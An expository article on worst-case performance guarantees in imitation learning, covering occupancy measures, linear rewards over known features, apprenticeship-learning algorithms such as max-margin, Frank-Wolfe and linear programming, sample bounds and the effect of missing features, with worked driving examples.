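# Worst-case guarantees in imitation learning: linear rewards over known features, and what survives without them

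## What a worst-case imitation guarantee promises

In imitation learning, a machine learning system (the learner) learns a task from recordings of someone who already performs it (the expert). Engineers use it when they can show good behaviour more easily than they can score it. Driving is a standard example. A driver trades off speed, lane position, distance to other cars and the risk of a collision. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights of that trade-off, whereas it is easy to record two minutes of driving in a simulator.

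A recording shows what the expert did but not how good it was. Some imitation methods still come with a proof that the learner will score nearly as well as the expert under a reward function that nobody has written down. The proof does this by covering every reward function in a stated set. How reassuring it is depends on a few definitions.

### The setting

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, and the learner takes an action a. For a driver, the state could be the positions and speeds of all nearby cars, and the action could be braking or steering left. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one run of a policy from a starting state.

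A reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to every state-action pair. The theory assumes that some such function measures how good the driving is, and that neither the learner nor its designers have access to it. A demonstration is therefore an expert trajectory without the rewards.

Later rewards count for less than early ones, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 at every step. The return of a policy is its expected discounted total:

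J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation averages over starting states, the policy's random choices and the dynamics. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights add up to 100, so a policy that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100. Some papers drop the discount and add up rewards over a fixed number of steps H.

The imitation gap under a reward r is the expert's return minus the learner's. The reward class is the set of reward functions that a guarantee is meant to cover. The worst-case gap is the largest imitation gap over that class, and a worst-case guarantee is a proven upper bound on it. The learner commits to one policy before the maximum is taken over the rewards, so the same policy has to do well under all of them. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) define the learning problem as choosing the policy that minimises the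 maximum gap over the class, though they work with costs, which flips the signs. This can be read as a game between a policy player and a reward player, who looks for the reward that most separates expert from learner.

### Why return is linear in the reward

The sum in J runs over time steps. Reordering it to run over state-action pairs turns out to be very useful. At step t, the expected reward is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at that moment, times r(s, a), added up over all pairs. Multiply by γᵗ, add over all t, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. What multiplies r(s, a) is then

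d(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

This d is the policy's occupancy measure. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) describes it as the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each pair. Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), though many authors rescale them to add up to 1. In terms of d the return is

J(π, r) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all pairs.

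The derivation does not depend on the form of r. The reward could be a neural network over camera images or a table of arbitrary numbers, and the return would still be a weighted sum of its values, with weights that depend only on the policy and the environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as splitting evaluation into a first step that maps the policy to its occupancy measure without involving the reward, and a second step that is linear in the reward.

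A policy can also be recovered from its occupancies, because dividing d(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s gives the probability of action a in that state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that finding the best policy for a given reward is therefore a linear program when the unknowns are occupancies, although the problem is nonconvex in the policy's parameters.

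The imitation gap is Σ (dₑ − dₗ) r, where dₑ is the expert's occupancy measure and dₗ is the learner's. If the class contains every reward with values between 0 and 1, the worst case is a reward of 1 on each state-action pair where the expert spends more time than the learner, and 0 everywhere else. The worst-case gap is then the sum of the expert's excess occupancy over those pairs. To make it small, the learner has to match the expert's occupancy almost everywhere, which is hard when there are more state-action pairs than anyone could visit in a lifetime of driving.

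### The stronger assumption: known features

The classical methods ask for less by assuming more. A feature is a number computed from a state or a state-action pair, and the feature map φ computes all k of them. A linear reward has the form r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where the designers know φ and do not know the weights w. Put this into the definition of return, and the weights come out in front of the expectation:

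J(π, r) = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. These k numbers determine the policy's return under every reward in the class, and k can be much smaller than the number of states. One of Abbeel and Ng's test problems was a 128 by 128 grid with 16,384 states, and they described its rewards with 64 features.

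It is easy to confuse the two kinds of linearity. Return is linear in the reward function always, by arithmetic. That the reward is linear in k known features is a claim about the world, and it can be false. It is also less restrictive than it sounds, since the features themselves may be as nonlinear as one likes. "Collision" is already a sharply nonlinear function of the cars' positions. Trouble starts when the true reward combines features in a way that the list does not include, for instance if speed is harmless on an empty road and bad close behind a lorry. No weighting of speed plus closeness reproduces that, although adding their product as a further feature would. (At the extreme, as Abbeel and Ng point out, one feature for each state-action pair makes every reward linear. The feature expectations are then simply the occupancy measure.)

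In an invented example with γ = 0.99, each feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 100.

| Feature | Expert's total | Learner's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of the limit | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| In the right-hand lane | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| In collision | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The reward class here contains all weightings whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the bound Abbeel and Ng use in their theorems. The reward player then puts all the weight on the largest difference, so the worst-case gap is 5. If the driver's true weights are in this class, the learner falls short by at most 5.

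The learner in the table also crashes three times as much as the expert, yet even a reward that depends only on collisions gives a gap of just 0.2, far below the bound of 5, because the weights are capped. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step in the right-hand lane and −1,000 per step in collision. Fitting it into the class means dividing it by 1,001, so a guarantee of 5 in the class's units becomes 5,005 in the original units, which would allow five extra steps in collision. (The actual gap is 205, nearly all of it from collisions.) Anyone judging a guarantee should therefore compare the bound with the penalty for the worst event on the list, not with the reward for an ordinary second of driving.

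### What the worst case ranges over

The guarantee takes the worst case only over rewards. Even for the worst reward, it averages the return over trajectories, so a driver who loses 1 on every trip and a driver who loses 100 on one trip in a hundred have the same expected return. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) notes that matching occupancy secures the expected return under an unknown reward but is risk-neutral, ignoring the variance and every other feature of how returns spread.

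There is some evidence that this matters in practice. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) studied generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a neural network is trained to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's while the learner is trained to make them indistinguishable. They recorded the costs of 250 trajectories of expert and learner on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, and found that very costly runs were more common for the learners. On most of the tasks they tested, the average cost of the worst runs was much higher for the learner than for the expert.

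A guarantee on expected return gives no protection against a rare disaster without a separate argument about the tails. It is less clear how much averaging is to blame. If the expert acts on the current state alone and the learner matches its occupancy measure exactly, the two policies agree in every state they visit, so their returns have the same distribution, including the tails. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) is therefore a little too sweeping in claiming that risk-neutral imitation cannot match the expert's tail risk. But real guarantees are approximate, and many cover only k feature totals, not the full occupancy measure. Experts may also act on past events. For example, a driver may stay cautious for the rest of the trip after a near miss, and a learner without memory can match that driver's average time in every situation while distributing the bad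 trips differently.

The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the learner matches the expert. Occupancy depends on the dynamics, so a learner that matches the expert on dry roads may not match the same expert on ice. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) bounds the imitation gap for all Markov decision processes, provided the functions the learner matches span the possible rewards. If the error in the matching game is ε, the gap is at most on the order of ε times the number of steps. This bound applies to each environment separately, so the learner has to achieve a small ε in the one where it will drive.

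The expert sets the standard, too. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remark that a learner which matches feature expectations does almost as well as the expert and also "almost as badly". Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator has a vivid case. One of their demonstrations came from a driver who was trying to hit as many cars as possible. On a scale where the lane features add up to 1, the collision feature came to 0.117 for this driver and 0.133 for the learner, against 0.0000 and 0.0001 when the demonstrator drove politely. By the terms of the guarantee the reckless learner is a success. Its return is close to the expert's under a reward that likes collisions and equally close under one that abhors them. The proof never required the expert to be any good. (Syed and Schapire go on to show how prior knowledge about which features are good can lift the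 learner above a poor expert.)

### Doing as well as the expert without knowing why

A learner does not have to work out what the expert wants in order to do as well. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, but the problem has no unique answer. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Many less trivial rewards also fit the expert's behaviour. For any function Φ of the state, we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory the discounted additions cancel in pairs until only −Φ(s₀) remains, so the return of every policy that starts from the same distribution shifts by the same amount. The new reward can look nothing like the old one, yet the learner cannot distinguish them from demonstrations.

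The worst-case guarantee avoids these problems by bounding the gap under every reward in the class. The true reward is in the class, so the bound covers it without anyone having to identify it. Abbeel and Ng state that their method may never recover the expert's reward and that their theory does not guarantee that any particular set of weights it finds along the way is correct.

The difference between matching an expert's performance and learning what the expert values matters when someone wants to reuse the learned reward weights. A driver may keep to the right because she likes the right-hand lane or because the cars on the left are fast, and on her usual road both explanations predict the same driving. Skalse and Abate find this ambiguity harmless as long as the inferred reward is used only in the environment it came from and the assumed model of the expert's behaviour is correct. They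 prove that if the discount factor changes, or the dynamics change in even one state, the rewards consistent with the old behaviour can lie as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. A worst-case imitation guarantee ensures that a policy does about as well as the expert in one environment, but it does not identify what the expert values, so an engineer should not assume that the learned reward will suit a new road.

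### Four questions for any guarantee

A proof that the learner does nearly as well as the expert can mean very different things in different papers. Four questions identify most of the differences.

- Which reward class does the maximum run over? Shani and colleagues set three side by side: all bounded costs, costs linear in known features, and bounded nonlinear functions of the features, typically neural networks. A larger class is more likely to contain the true reward and gives the reward player more ways to find a difference.
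- How many demonstrations does the bound need? The expert's feature expectations are averages that the learner has to estimate from a finite number of recordings, and the estimation error goes straight into the guarantee. In Abbeel and Ng's theorem the sufficient number grows slightly faster than k. Practice does not substitute for recordings, either: the bound of Shani and colleagues keeps an error term that depends on the number of expert trajectories, however long the learner interacts with the environment.
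- What computation does it take to find the policy? The early algorithms solve a complete planning problem at every iteration, with a different reward each time. Shani and colleagues replace that with one small update of the policy and one of the cost. Proofs often assume an exact solver, and with a neural network nobody has one.
- What does the learner have to know about the dynamics? It may have the transition probabilities, or a simulator, or permission to practise in the real environment, or nothing beyond the recordings. For a car, practising means driving badly on a real road for a while, so a guarantee that rests on free exploration may be unusable even when its other terms are generous.

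## Getting the guarantee when the reward is linear in known features

With a linear reward over k known features, the learner only has to bring its k feature totals close to the expert's. The classical methods differ mainly in how they search for a policy that does this.

### Close features imply close returns

Write μₑ for the expert's feature expectations. Under a linear reward with weights w, the imitation gap of a policy π is w · (μₑ − μ(π)). A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

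|w · μₑ − w · μ(π)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μₑ − μ(π)‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. Suppose that w lies in the unit ball, meaning ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, and that the learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's. Then the gap is at most ε. The distance on the right does not depend on w, so a single policy gets the same bound under every weighting in the ball, including the true one. Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 method on this inequality.

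The bound is also tight, because the gap equals the distance when the reward player picks the unit vector pointing from μ(π) towards μₑ. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) use this to restate imitation as a geometric problem, in which the policy with the smallest worst-case gap over the ball is the one whose feature expectations are nearest to the expert's.

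The right measure of distance between feature totals depends on the shape of the weight set. In the invented driving example, where the feature totals differed by −2, 5 and −0.2, the worst-case gap was 5 for weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Over the unit ball it is 5.39, because the reward player can spread the weights over all three differences. The ball contains every weighting from the smaller set, so a guarantee over the ball covers both, but it requires many more demonstrations.

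### A game in which both sides can average

The reward player picks w and the policy player picks π in a zero-sum game with payoff w · (μₑ − μ(π)). Such games are tractable when each player's options form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two options is also an option, and when the payoff of that average is the same weighted average of the two options' payoffs.

The reward player's side is easy. The unit ball is convex, and so is the simplex, the set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. On the policy player's side, the obvious kind of averaging fails. Take one policy that keeps to the left lane and another that keeps to the right. A driver who tossed a coin at every step to decide which to follow would weave across the road, and the resulting feature totals would resemble neither. Abbeel and Ng toss the coin once instead, before the trip starts, and follow the chosen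 policy to the end. With probability λ for π₁ and 1 − λ for π₂, the feature expectations are exactly

λ μ(π₁) + (1 − λ) μ(π₂).

With such mixtures allowed, the attainable feature expectations fill the convex hull of those of the deterministic policies. An engineer may not want a car that picks its driving policy at random each morning. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to replace the mixture with a single policy that has the same feature expectations. The method averages the policies' occupancy measures, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. In each state, the new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its averaged occupancy.

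Convexity on both sides means that von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, so the value of the game does not depend on who moves first. To see why this is useful, suppose there are two policies, with feature expectations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the expert has (0.6, 0.4). If the reward player has to announce w first, the policy player picks the policy whose feature has the larger weight, which is always at least as good as the expert's 0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂. So for every reward there is a policy that does as well as the expert. But neither policy does so for all rewards. For example, under a reward on the second feature alone, the policy at (1, 0) falls short by 0.4. The theorem implies that if there is a good enough policy for every reward, then there is one mixture of policies that is good enough for all rewards. The guarantee needs this stronger statement, but we can check the weaker one for each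 reward separately with a planner, an algorithm that finds an optimal policy for a given reward.

The theorem does not give a method for finding the mixture. Having each player respond to the other's last move does not work. In the toy problem, the reward player responds to (1, 0) by rewarding the second feature, the policy player switches to (0, 1), the reward player then rewards the first feature, and the cycle repeats forever. Even the average over the cycle, (0.5, 0.5), does not match the expert's features. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on an explanatory website, notes that responding to the opponent's last move is generally a bad way to learn a game, and that simple iterative rules with strong guarantees exist.

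Those rules are the no-regret methods, and the proof that they work is short. Let v be the largest margin by which a single mixture can beat the expert under every w in the weight set. (If matching is the best anyone can do, v is 0.) In round t the reward player announces w_t, and the policy player responds with a policy π_t that is optimal for it. Some mixture beats the expert by at least v under every reward, so the optimal response does too:

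w_t · (μ(π_t) − μₑ) ≥ v.

Average this over T rounds. By the no-regret property, the reward player's announced weights did nearly as well on average as the best fixed w in hindsight, with a shortfall R_T that shrinks as T grows. So for every fixed w, the average of w · (μ(π_t) − μₑ) is at least v − R_T. That average is what a mixture ψ earns if it picks one of the T policies uniformly at random, which gives

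w · μ(ψ) ≥ w · μₑ + v − R_T for every w in the set.

If the planner's answers are only within η of optimal, the right-hand side loses another η.

### Abbeel and Ng's two methods

The max-margin method of 2004 keeps a growing list of policies.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the w in the unit ball under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
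3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute an optimal policy for the reward w · φ, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a quadratic program, the same one a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points, here the expert's single point and the points on the list. When the loop stops, for every w in the ball, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert. That policy may depend on w, so one more step is needed. The designers can look through the list and pick a policy they like, as Abbeel and Ng did after 30 iterations in all their driving experiments. Or they can compute the point nearest to μₑ in the convex hull of the list and mix the policies accordingly, so that the guarantee holds without anyone's judgement. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies, however long the list is.

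The projection method replaces the quadratic program with a formula. It keeps a point μ̄, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far. Each round sets w = μₑ − μ̄, uses the planner to find an optimal policy under w, and moves μ̄ to the point closest to μₑ on the line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations.

The toy problem takes one round. Start at μ̄ = (1, 0).

- The weights are w = (0.6, 0.4) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.4).
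- Under these weights the policy at (1, 0) scores −0.4 and the policy at (0, 1) scores 0.4, so the planner returns the policy at (0, 1).
- The direction from μ̄ to the new point is (−1, 1). The best step length is the dot product of w with this direction, divided by the direction's squared length: 0.8 / 2 = 0.4.
- The new running point is (1, 0) + 0.4 · (−1, 1) = (0.6, 0.4).

The distance to the expert is now zero. The method returns a mixture that follows the first policy with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The final weights are (0, 0), so the method does not recover the expert's reward.

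Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ) ε)).

### Why the projection method slows down, and a fix

Zahavy and colleagues recognised the projection method as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general procedure from 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. At each step, Frank–Wolfe only has to minimise a linear function over the set, without projecting onto it. In imitation learning, that step is ordinary planning, even when the set of attainable feature expectations has too many corners to list. There can be as many corners as there are deterministic policies, and for Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 states with four actions, that number has nearly 10,000 digits. Standard results for Frank–Wolfe also remove the logarithm from the bound.

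The same analysis explains why progress can be slow. If the toy problem has a third policy, with feature expectations (0, 0), and the algorithm starts there, the distance to the expert is 0.72 at the start, then 0.40, 0.21 and 0.17 after one, two and three rounds. The useless starting policy causes the delay because each round only dilutes it, and it still makes up 23% of the mixture after the third round. This situation is common because an expert who is optimal for some linear reward sits on the boundary of the attainable set, just as (0.6, 0.4) lies on the edge between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

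Zahavy and colleagues therefore add "away steps". In each round the algorithm also computes the direction pointing directly away from the worst policy in the current mixture, and moves that way if the descent is steeper. In the toy problem, the third round becomes an away step that removes the starting policy from the mixture and cuts the distance from 0.21 to 0.014. The fourth round reaches the expert exactly.

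With away steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), while the other iterative methods need a number proportional to 1/ε². But the bound also depends on a constant C, which measures how far apart the faces of the attainable set are and varies with the dynamics and the features. In the bound, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 8k / ((1 − γ)² C²) rounds, which is 8,000 rounds for k = 10, γ = 0.9 and an optimistic value of C = 1. The theoretical advantage thus appears only at very high precision, which is of little use when the expert's own feature totals are rough estimates. In experiments on a 5 by 5 grid and in a driving simulator, with ten runs each, the variant with away steps was clearly faster, however.

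### Multiplicative weights and the linear program

Syed and Schapire applied a no-regret rule directly in 2007. Their reward player starts with equal weights on all k features. After each planning step, it compares the new policy's totals with the expert's. It lowers the weight of features on which the policy did well relative to those on which it fell short, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The output is the uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds. For this rule, the shortfall R_T is of order √(log k) / ((1 − γ)√T), so on the order of log k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) rounds are enough. Ignoring constants, that is 230 rounds for k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, compared with 1,000 for the projection method. Part of the reduction comes from restricting the weights to the simplex instead of allowing the whole ball.

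The linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire does away with rounds. Its unknowns are the occupancies d(s, a) and one number B:

maximise B, subject to

- Σ d(s, a) φᵢ(s, a) ≥ μₑ,ᵢ + B for each feature i,
- Σₐ d(s, a) = P(s₀ = s) + γ Σ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for each state s,
- d(s, a) ≥ 0.

The middle constraint requires the discounted time in each state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted inflow, which ensures that some policy produces these occupancies. B is the learner's smallest margin over the expert on any single feature. Under any weighting from the simplex, the learner's margin is a weighted average of its margins on the single features, so it is at least B.

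Syed and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf solver was up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing methods in their experiments, and it returns an ordinary stationary policy. Abbeel and Ng had suggested something similar at the end of their 2004 paper but expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small problems. The program has one unknown per state-action pair, about 65,000 for their grid, and needs every transition probability, so it can't be used for a car that sees the road through a camera.

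| Solver | Weight set | Work per round | Rounds, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | Unit ball | Quadratic program and planning | k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) |
| Projection (Frank–Wolfe) | Unit ball | Planning | k/((1−γ)²ε²) |
| Frank–Wolfe with away steps | Unit ball | Planning and a check of past policies | k/((1−γ)²C²) · log(1/ε) |
| Multiplicative weights | Simplex | Planning | log k/((1−γ)²ε²) |
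| Linear program | Simplex | None | Solved once |

### Matching the expert or beating it

The weight set also determines whether the learner can improve on the expert. The unit ball is symmetric, so for every reward that gives a feature positive weight, it contains one that gives it an equal negative weight. If the learner's feature totals differ from the expert's at all, it therefore scores worse than the expert under some reward in the set. The margin v cannot be above zero, so in the worst case the learner can do no better than match the expert's totals.

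Suppose the toy problem has another policy with feature expectations (0.8, 0.7), both higher than the expert's. Over the ball, its worst-case gap is 0.36, which occurs when the reward gives both features negative weights, so the 60/40 mixture is still the better answer. Now suppose the designers know that neither feature is ever bad. The weights then lie in the simplex, and the new policy beats the expert by at least 0.2 under every allowed weighting. The solvers for the simplex will find this policy or a better one. Syed and Schapire point out that their method works even without an expert. Setting μₑ to zero makes the game a search for the policy with the highest guaranteed return over all allowed weightings.

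Fixing the signs of the weights is a further assumption, though, and designers can get it wrong. For example, more speed is good only up to a point, but if its weight is assumed to be positive, nothing in the objective keeps the learner from exceeding the expert's speed. If the signs are unknown, the designers can list every feature twice, once with a minus sign. The simplex over the 2k entries then covers all weightings whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and the learner is back to matching the expert's features.

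### How many demonstrations are enough

So far μₑ was exact. In practice it is an average over m recorded trajectories, and Abbeel and Ng bound the error of that average feature by feature. Multiplied by 1 − γ, each feature's discounted total in a recording lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray from their mean, gives a probability of at most 2·exp(−2τ²m) that one feature's average is off by more than τ, and at most k times that for any of the k features. The proof allows each feature total an error of ε/(2√k), so that the whole vector is off by at most ε/2. The other ε/2 is for the solver. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee then holds if

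m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Take k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The fraction is 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 and the logarithm is about 6, so roughly 12,000 demonstrations are enough. Feature totals run from 0 to 10 here, so ε = 1 means an accuracy of a tenth of the range. Halving ε quadruples the number. (The recordings do not have to go on forever. At γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to any total.)

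If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the gap depends only on the largest error in a single feature. Each total may then be off by ε/2 instead of ε/(2√k), and the factor k in front of the logarithm disappears:

m ≥ 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

which is about 1,200. Curiously, Abbeel and Ng assume such weights in their theorems but still need the larger number, because they measure the distance to the expert in Euclidean length. To benefit from the smaller one, the solver has to control the largest single-feature difference too, as the linear program with doubled features does. An engineer who can defend the smaller weight set saves nine tenths of the demonstrations in this example, and with 100 features the saving would be 99%.

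Both numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and they are pessimistic for a consistent expert because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a feature total that varies between its minimum and maximum from one demonstration to the next. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a fixed-horizon bound that uses the actual variance of the expert's totals. With ten features, ten steps and a standard deviation of 1 in each total, its formula gives a gap of at most 1 over the whole unit ball after about 1,600 demonstrations, compared with 12,000 in the worst-case calculation.

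An early gridworld experiment by Abbeel and Ng suggested that even fewer demonstrations are needed in practice. Each of the 64 features marked one square region of the grid, and the true reward gave random positive weights to about a tenth of them. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than were needed by methods that copied the expert's actions state by state or region by region. It needed even fewer when it was given the rewarded regions in advance.

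The comparison favoured the algorithm in several ways. The algorithm received exactly the features that made up the reward, along with an exact planner and the true dynamics. It was also scored by the best policy on its list, which one can identify only by knowing the reward. The experiment shows how much a correct linear model can save, without testing whether a linear model is correct.

### A faster rate for a different quantity

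In both formulas, the gap shrinks like 1/√m. A 2026 result has 1/n in its headline bound, where n is also the number of expert trajectories, but it does not improve on the numbers above.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning, which adds β times the randomness of the policy's action choices to its return. The bonus makes the optimal policy unique for every reward: it gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with its expected future return. The learner picks the w that minimises the best attainable return, bonus included, minus the expert's average return in the recordings. This loss is convex in w. (Fitting the same kind of policy by maximum likelihood is in general a nonconvex problem when the dynamics are random.)

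For linear rewards, the paper proves that two errors fall like 1/n. The first is the squared error in the weights, measured so that directions with more influence on behaviour count for more. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories, minus the lowest divergence achievable within the reward class. This divergence measures how easily the two distributions can be told apart. The theorem requires features without redundant directions and a minimum number of trajectories, which grows as β shrinks. If the expert is optimal for some regularised reward in the class and the dynamics are deterministic, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

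None of this bounds the imitation gap at the rate 1/n. For two similar distributions, the divergence behaves like a squared difference, so converting it into a bound on the difference in return generally involves a square root. With 100 times as many demonstrations, the excess divergence falls by a factor of 100 and the bound on the gap by a factor of 10. The paper's theorem on the gap, which applies when the true reward is inside the class, also has the 1/√n rate. Its bound includes a penalty proportional to β, so the designers have to shrink β as the data grow or set it to zero.

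The trajectory result is still valuable because two policies with nearly the same distribution over trajectories have nearly the same return under any bounded reward, including rewards that are not linear in the features. But the learner can only match the expert's distribution this closely if some reward in the class induces behaviour like the expert's. Otherwise, only the excess divergence goes to zero, not the divergence itself.

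### When the dynamics are unknown

All the solvers have to compute μ(π) and plan, so they need either the transition probabilities or a simulator to stand in for them. Zahavy and colleagues give a version of Frank–Wolfe that estimates the learner's feature expectations from simulated trips. The number of trips per round grows with the square of the round number. If the learner has neither the transition probabilities nor a simulator, it has to explore.

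*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) proves a guarantee for a learner that is given neither the dynamics nor the expert's actions. Its only expert data are the reward features of the state-action pairs the expert visited. Video of a car is similar, since it shows how the car moves but not what the driver does with the pedals. The learner can also try actions in the environment.

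The method is again the zero-sum game. The reward player updates its weights by gradient steps, using the expert's recorded features and those from the learner's latest episode. The policy player runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that can handle rewards changing every episode. The algorithm encourages exploration by adding a bonus to actions with uncertain outcomes. Where the uncertainty is very large, it plans as if the action might lead to an imaginary "heaven" state that gives the maximal reward forever, which keeps its estimates from growing without limit.

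To come within ε of the expert, with H = 1/(1 − γ), the learner needs on the order of

- W²H²/ε² recorded feature vectors, where W bounds the length of w, and
- d³H^4.5 · log|A| / ε² episodes of practice, where d counts the features of the reward and the dynamics together and |A| is the number of actions,

up to logarithmic factors. Neither count can have a better dependence on ε. The authors show this with problems that have just two states. In one of them, the learner has unlimited expert data and therefore knows which state the expert prefers, but it has to find out by trial which action leads there. No amount of expert data can replace this practice. In the other, practice is unlimited, but the expert spends only slightly more than half its time in the good state, and it takes about 1/ε² samples to tell which state that is. When the recordings do include the actions and the expert is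 deterministic, about 1/ε samples can be enough.

The practice term is the least practical part of the theory. With d = 10, γ = 0.9, five actions and ε = 1, it comes to about 50 million episodes, ignoring constant factors, while the proven minimum is about 1,000. Moulin and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the dependence on d and H, so the true requirement may be much lower. They also assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities, as well as the expert's reward, are linear in known features. Each transition probability is a dot product of known features of the state and action with unknown numbers that depend on the next state.

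A learner that knows the dynamics has an advantage over one that only copies actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a result showing that copying from recordings alone can, in the worst case, produce errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Feature matching avoids this as long as the true reward is in the class, because it evaluates each policy by the feature totals it would produce over the whole trip.

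### Where each assumption enters the proof

| Assumption | Step that uses it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is linear in the features | Moving w outside the expectation, so that the gap is w · (μₑ − μ(π)) | Matching μₑ leaves a gap from the residual, the part of the reward that the features miss |
| The features are known | Estimating μₑ from recordings and computing μ(π) | The learner has no fixed list of totals to match |
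| The weight set is convex | The minimax theorem and the no-regret bound for the reward player | Little changes: the designers can use the convex hull of the set, which leaves every policy's worst-case gap the same |
| A planner solves each reward | The step w_t · (μ(π_t) − μₑ) ≥ v in every round | An error of η in each round adds η to the final gap |
| The learner has access to the dynamics | Planning, and evaluating μ(π) for policies the expert never used | The learner has to practise in the environment, and the proof needs further assumptions about how it behaves |

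## Testing whether the features are good enough

Feature matching gives a guarantee for every reward that is linear in the listed features, but the list can be wrong. It may leave something out, use the wrong units, or include something the learner cannot achieve, or the learner may see only part of it. Only some of these failures show up in the training numbers.

### A feature missing from the list

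Suppose the true reward is only approximately linear:

r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + u(s, a),

where u is the residual, the part that the weighted features miss. Return is linear in the reward, so the imitation gap splits in two:

J(πₑ, r) − J(πₗ, r) = w · (μₑ − μₗ) + Σ (dₑ − dₗ) u.

Feature matching shrinks the term w · (μₑ − μₗ) and does nothing about the residual term. Let b be the largest absolute value of u. The entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the residual can raise the expert's return by at most b/(1 − γ) and lower the learner's by at most the same amount. Hence

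imitation gap ≤ feature gap + 2b/(1 − γ).

The split is not unique. The bound holds for every w in the weight set, so it holds for the best w even if nobody knows which one that is. A larger weight set may leave a smaller residual, but it also makes the worst-case feature gap larger.

Abbeel and Ng mention this case in a remark after their theorem on the number of demonstrations. They describe a "graceful degradation", in which the learner falls short of the expert by at most O(‖u‖∞), a constant times the largest residual. The constant grows with the horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 200, so a residual of 0.01 per step allows a loss of 2 on a return scale of 100. At γ = 0.999 the same residual allows a loss of 20 on a scale of 1,000. The remark is fair for the loss per step, which never exceeds 2b, but misleading for anyone who compares the residual with a bound on the whole return.

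Residuals can easily be much larger than 0.01. One example is the driver for whom speed is harmless on an empty road but bad close behind a lorry. Suppose speed and closeness each range from 0 to 1, and the true reward is minus their product. The best linear approximation is 1/4 minus half the sum of the two features, and its error is as large as 1/4. The constant needs no feature of its own, because it changes every return by the same amount. With γ = 0.99, the residual term is 2 · 0.25 · 100 = 50, which is half the return scale.

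The loss can be that large. Suppose a lorry is right ahead half the time and the road is empty otherwise. The expert drives at full speed on the empty road and crawls behind the lorries, while the learner does the reverse. Both have a speed total of 50 and a closeness total of 50, yet the expert's return is 0 and the learner's is −50.

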